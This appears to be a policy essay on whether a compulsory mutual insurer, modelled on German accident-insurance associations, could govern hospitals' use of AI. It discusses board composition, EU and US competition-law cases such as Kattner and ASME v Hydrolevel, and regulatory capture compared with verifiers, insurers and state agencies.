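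This is only one case, and the operators were outnumbered regardless of the other firms' size. They got a roughly fair figure because they could appeal to someone outside the BG.

BGs also tried to keep out risky firms. In 1889 a metal BG in southern Germany tried to exclude Lorenz, a company that filled cartridges with gunpowder, arguing that it belonged with the chemical industry. If the BG had been able to charge Lorenz correctly for its risk, it would have had no reason to object. Employers had distrusted each other from the beginning. Max Rösler, who worked on a tariff for ceramics in 1885, wrote that firms feared being cheated because "each manufacturer believed his firm to be the least dangerous".

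### What protects the BGs today

In 1884 employers alone ran the BGs. Insured people now hold half the seats in each assembly, so employers can't pass a rule on their own. The labour ministry must approve prevention rules, and a federal office must approve the tariffs of most BGs. If an insurer breaks the law, its supervisor must first advise it to correct the breach and can then order it to, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Employers who think a BG has overcharged them can go to court.

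Workers' seats help most against weak rules, because workers are the ones who get hurt. But with half the votes, workers can block a bad rule but need some employers' support to pass a good one. If every employer votes against a rule requiring skylight covers, it fails. The ministry has a similar problem, because it can only approve rules that the assembly has passed.

Equal seats therefore make it easier to protect existing rules than to create new ones. A mutual for AI would start with no rules, so members who wanted weak rules would only have to stall.

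Workers have less reason to care how employers divide the costs among themselves. They may even welcome a rule that keeps out a competitor, since it protects their jobs too. Firms harmed by these kinds of capture depend on the state and the courts, and the courts give BGs wide discretion. The pastry business had to pay on a class figure of 6.0 when its own was 4.0, about the same mismatch as the steamroller operators had. A small group probably gets more protection from an official who checks the tariff before it takes effect than from a lawsuit afterwards.

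### Who would speak for the people AI harms?

Workers are unusually well suited to their role in a BG because they face the danger themselves, know the workplace, and have unions that can train and nominate them. (Unions and employers' associations often nominate exactly as many candidates as there are seats, so no vote is held.) No group in a deployer mutual has all these advantages.

| Who could fill the seats | What they would bring | The difficulty |
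|---|---|---|
| Employees | They know how staff really use AI | They may want rules that protect their jobs or hide their mistakes |
| Patients | They suffer the harm | They rarely know that AI was involved |
| Customers and job applicants | They suffer the harm | They soon move on, and few belong to any organisation |
| Public appointees | They don't depend on the members | They depend on whoever appointed them |

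Employees are the obvious choice to control the mutual because they know how the work is done, but their own interests could shape the rules. A radiologist, for example, knows whether colleagues really look at the images they approve. But radiologists would gain from a rule that made them read every image, whether or not it helped patients.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects interest groups in health care, law, finance and education to lobby for rules that make AI less useful. One example is a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Such a rule can be sensible, and the hospital mutual might adopt one. Its board should ask employees what happens in practice, then look at the number of errors before deciding what to require.

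Patients don't have this conflict, but a patient who attends four meetings a year could easily defer to hospital executives who have staff to brief them. Patients' representatives would need pay, training and a technical adviser who doesn't work for the mutual's managers. Patients' organisations that take no money from hospitals or AI suppliers could nominate them. For job applicants, an appointee from a public body that deals with discrimination may be the only realistic representative.

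A hospital mutual with a 20-seat board could give eight seats to hospitals, two to clinical staff, six to patients and four to public appointees. Hospitals and their staff would together hold ten votes, enough to block a rule but not to pass one alone. Members can also capture a mutual by stalling, so any five representatives should be able to send a proposed rule to the ministry, which could adopt it if the board did nothing for a year.

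The hospitals could decide among themselves how to split the bill, subject to the state's approval. Capping the votes of any one hospital group would give small hospitals some protection.

### Can the law make firms join?

A company that has to join a mutual may object that it could buy the same insurance elsewhere. Kattner, a German company that made steel staircases and balconies, raised this objection in 2004. It had an offer from a Danish insurer to cover the same risks on the same terms, and it told its BG that it was leaving at the end of the year. The BG replied that leaving was legally impossible. Kattner sued, and a court in Saxony asked the EU's highest court whether the BG was subject to competition law and whether compulsory membership broke EU law.

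The answer came in the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Kattner Stahlbau GmbH v Maschinenbau- und Metall- Berufsgenossenschaft* (2009). EU competition law applies to "undertakings", which are bodies that carry on an economic activity. The court held that a BG is not an undertaking if its scheme meets two conditions:

- **Solidarity.** Contributions don't strictly follow risk, and benefits don't strictly follow contributions. The BGs also had to share the excess costs of any BG whose spending was far above average.
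- **State supervision.** BGs may draw up their own tariffs, but the law lists what they must take into account and which benefits they pay.

The court thought the German scheme appeared to meet both, but left the court in Saxony to confirm it.

Compulsory membership was a separate issue, because it can restrict foreign insurers' freedom to sell their services in Germany. A country may justify the restriction if it is necessary to keep the social security system financially stable. According to DGUV's summary of the case, the court in Saxony had to decide whether the scheme was necessary for that purpose. The argument for compulsion is that it prevents adverse selection.

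A deployer mutual might not get the same treatment, because the court relied partly on work-accident insurance being a traditional branch of social security. No-fault payments to injured patients might count as something similar, but cover for a hospital's legal liability looks much more like ordinary insurance.

Tying premiums closely to each hospital's risk gives hospitals a better reason to be careful, but it makes the mutual look less like a solidarity scheme. The German scheme already had risk classes when the court considered it, so a mutual could probably vary premiums by risk at least that much.

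If a court treated the mutual as an undertaking, it might still let the mutual operate. In *Albany* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that a compulsory Dutch pension fund was an undertaking but could keep its monopoly.

### When rivals write the rules together

American antitrust (competition) law would be a serious obstacle for firms that set up a mutual themselves. Hospitals compete with each other, as do banks, and competitors can break the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, if they agree on prices or jointly refuse to deal with someone. Insurers are partly exempt from antitrust law, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts.

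Some of the powers that would make a deployer mutual effective would be legally risky unless a law authorized them. If 600 hospitals agreed not to buy from AI suppliers that cap their liability, a supplier could call the agreement a boycott. Members would also have to avoid discussing their prices for patients at the mutual's meetings.

Ball thinks AI developers need an intermediary, because exchanging even safety information directly could lead to an antitrust investigation. A mutual could be that intermediary for deployers. It could warn every bank that a fraud model had started to fail without revealing which bank had reported it.

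Safety codes can also hurt a newcomer. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with over 90,000 members, writes codes for boilers and other equipment. The codes are advisory, but many federal, state and local rules incorporate them. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the codes have "a powerful economic influence".

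Hydrolevel had developed a new safety device for boilers. Quimbee, which summarises cases for law students, explains that a vice president of a competitor was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee for such devices. He asked ASME whether Hydrolevel's device met the code. ASME's reply cast doubt on the device's safety, and the competitor used the reply to discourage customers. Hydrolevel sued, and the Supreme Court held ASME liable, six to three. The case later settled for $4.75 million.

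The subcommittee's chairman worked for an insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, which is now called HSB and sells AI liability cover. Hydrolevel sued the insurer too, and it settled out of court. Weil cites boiler inspection as a success for insurers, and it may well have been. But an insurer's interest in preventing accidents did not stop the competitor from using the code against Hydrolevel.

Involving public officials doesn't remove the legal risk either. The U.S. Department of Justice brought its own Sherman Act case against ASME and a national board of boiler inspectors. According to the complaint, the board's members were the chief inspectors of states, cities and other places that followed the ASME code. The parties agreed to a judgment without any admission, so the case doesn't prove that ASME or the board broke the law.

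A state can protect a mutual from antitrust claims only if the state keeps control of it. In North Carolina, a state dental board made up mostly of practising dentists told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court refused the board immunity because the state had not actively supervised it. Both American and European courts make this protection depend on state supervision, so a mutual that gained more independence from its ministry could lose it.

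### Would another rule-maker be harder to capture?

Any rule-maker can come under pressure from the firms it regulates. The table compares rule-makers by who chooses them and what they lose if they give in.

| Rule-maker | Who chooses it | What it loses by being lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | The firm it certifies | Its licence, if the state notices |
| Ball's private bodies | The firm, from a licensed list | Its licence, and its clients lose their legal protection |
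| Investor-owned insurer | The firm it insures | Its shareholders' money |
| Compulsory mutual | The law | Its members' money |
| State agency | The law | Public trust, if people find out |

#### Verifiers

A verifier that fails many clients loses business to one that passes them. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped around for good ratings. The state can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, as it can in Connecticut's pilot. But recognising leniency requires much of the expertise that the state hoped verifiers would supply.

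Defenders of verifiers point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark people still trust even though manufacturers pay for the tests of their own products. Weil replies that the laboratory earned its authority when it answered to fire insurers, who paid for its mistakes. He thinks the arrangement still works because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they look for the mark. Patients, by contrast, are unlikely to choose a hospital by its AI certificate.

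#### Competing private bodies

Ball, who had a fellowship at Fathom, the non-profit that promotes verifiers, proposes licensing several private bodies that would compete on cost and methods. AI developers could choose whether to join one. Those that met its standards and passed a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. A government could try a similar scheme for deployers.

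Under Ball's proposal, a government commission can revoke the licence of a body that ignores its clients' failures. Every client then loses its protection at once, even those that did nothing wrong, which would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. But the commission might not dare to use this power against a body that had certified several of the largest companies.

Ball also admits that these bodies would probably hire people with a financial interest in AI companies. Possible remedies include making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. A deployer mutual could do the same for its inspectors.

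Ball's best argument is that a monopoly regulator gives every interest group one place to apply pressure, and nobody can leave if it becomes slow or expensive. This applies to a compulsory mutual as much as to a government. A hospital would have to follow the mutual's rules even if it found them pointless. But if the hospital could switch, it could also avoid good rules, and its patients might never know.

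#### Investor-owned insurers

An investor-owned insurer pays for the accidents it fails to prevent, and its shareholders don't run the hospitals it inspects. This independence is an advantage over a mutual, but hospitals can move to an insurer that scrutinizes them less. Weil prefers insurers to verifiers but accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe too large for it to cover. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Applying the same rules to a mutual would make it harder for its members to hide a weak inspection.

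#### A state agency

The case for a state agency is that it answers to voters, who include patients and job applicants, and doesn't need the votes of the firms it regulates. Ball replies that these firms often shape an agency's rules without any corruption, because the agency relies on their expertise. Legislatures may also underfund it. Ball says, for example, that the US office that enforces export controls on AI chips lacks the funds to do its job properly, even though both parties have supported the controls.

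Governments can also want weaker rules than insurers do, as the German labour ministry did in the dispute over safety officers.

### Could a mutual and the state work together?

A mutual might still leave the state with too little expertise of its own. If the mutual employs everyone who understands hospital AI, the ministry may approve whatever the mutual sends it, and nobody outside will notice when the members take control. Trout calls the concern that private regulation will crowd out public regulation "very warranted". America's nuclear regulator has already cited the industry's safety culture to justify fewer inspections.

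Trout replies that private and public regulation can strengthen each other. The threat of government action can keep a private body strict, as it did with the nuclear institute. Insurers can also try out ideas that governments later require of everyone. For example, they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Insurers might also lobby to protect their customers from lawsuits. Trout is not very worried about this, and cites a study of changes to American liability law in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had a large influence. A mutual might be more persuasive, because hospitals and their insurer would be asking for the same thing.

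A mutual could supplement the state only if the state kept some inspectors of its own. Each year they could visit 30 of the 600 hospitals, chosen at random, without telling the mutual which ones. At the mutual's rate of 12 hospitals per inspector, this would take about three people. They could publish how often they found a broken rule that the mutual's inspectors had missed.
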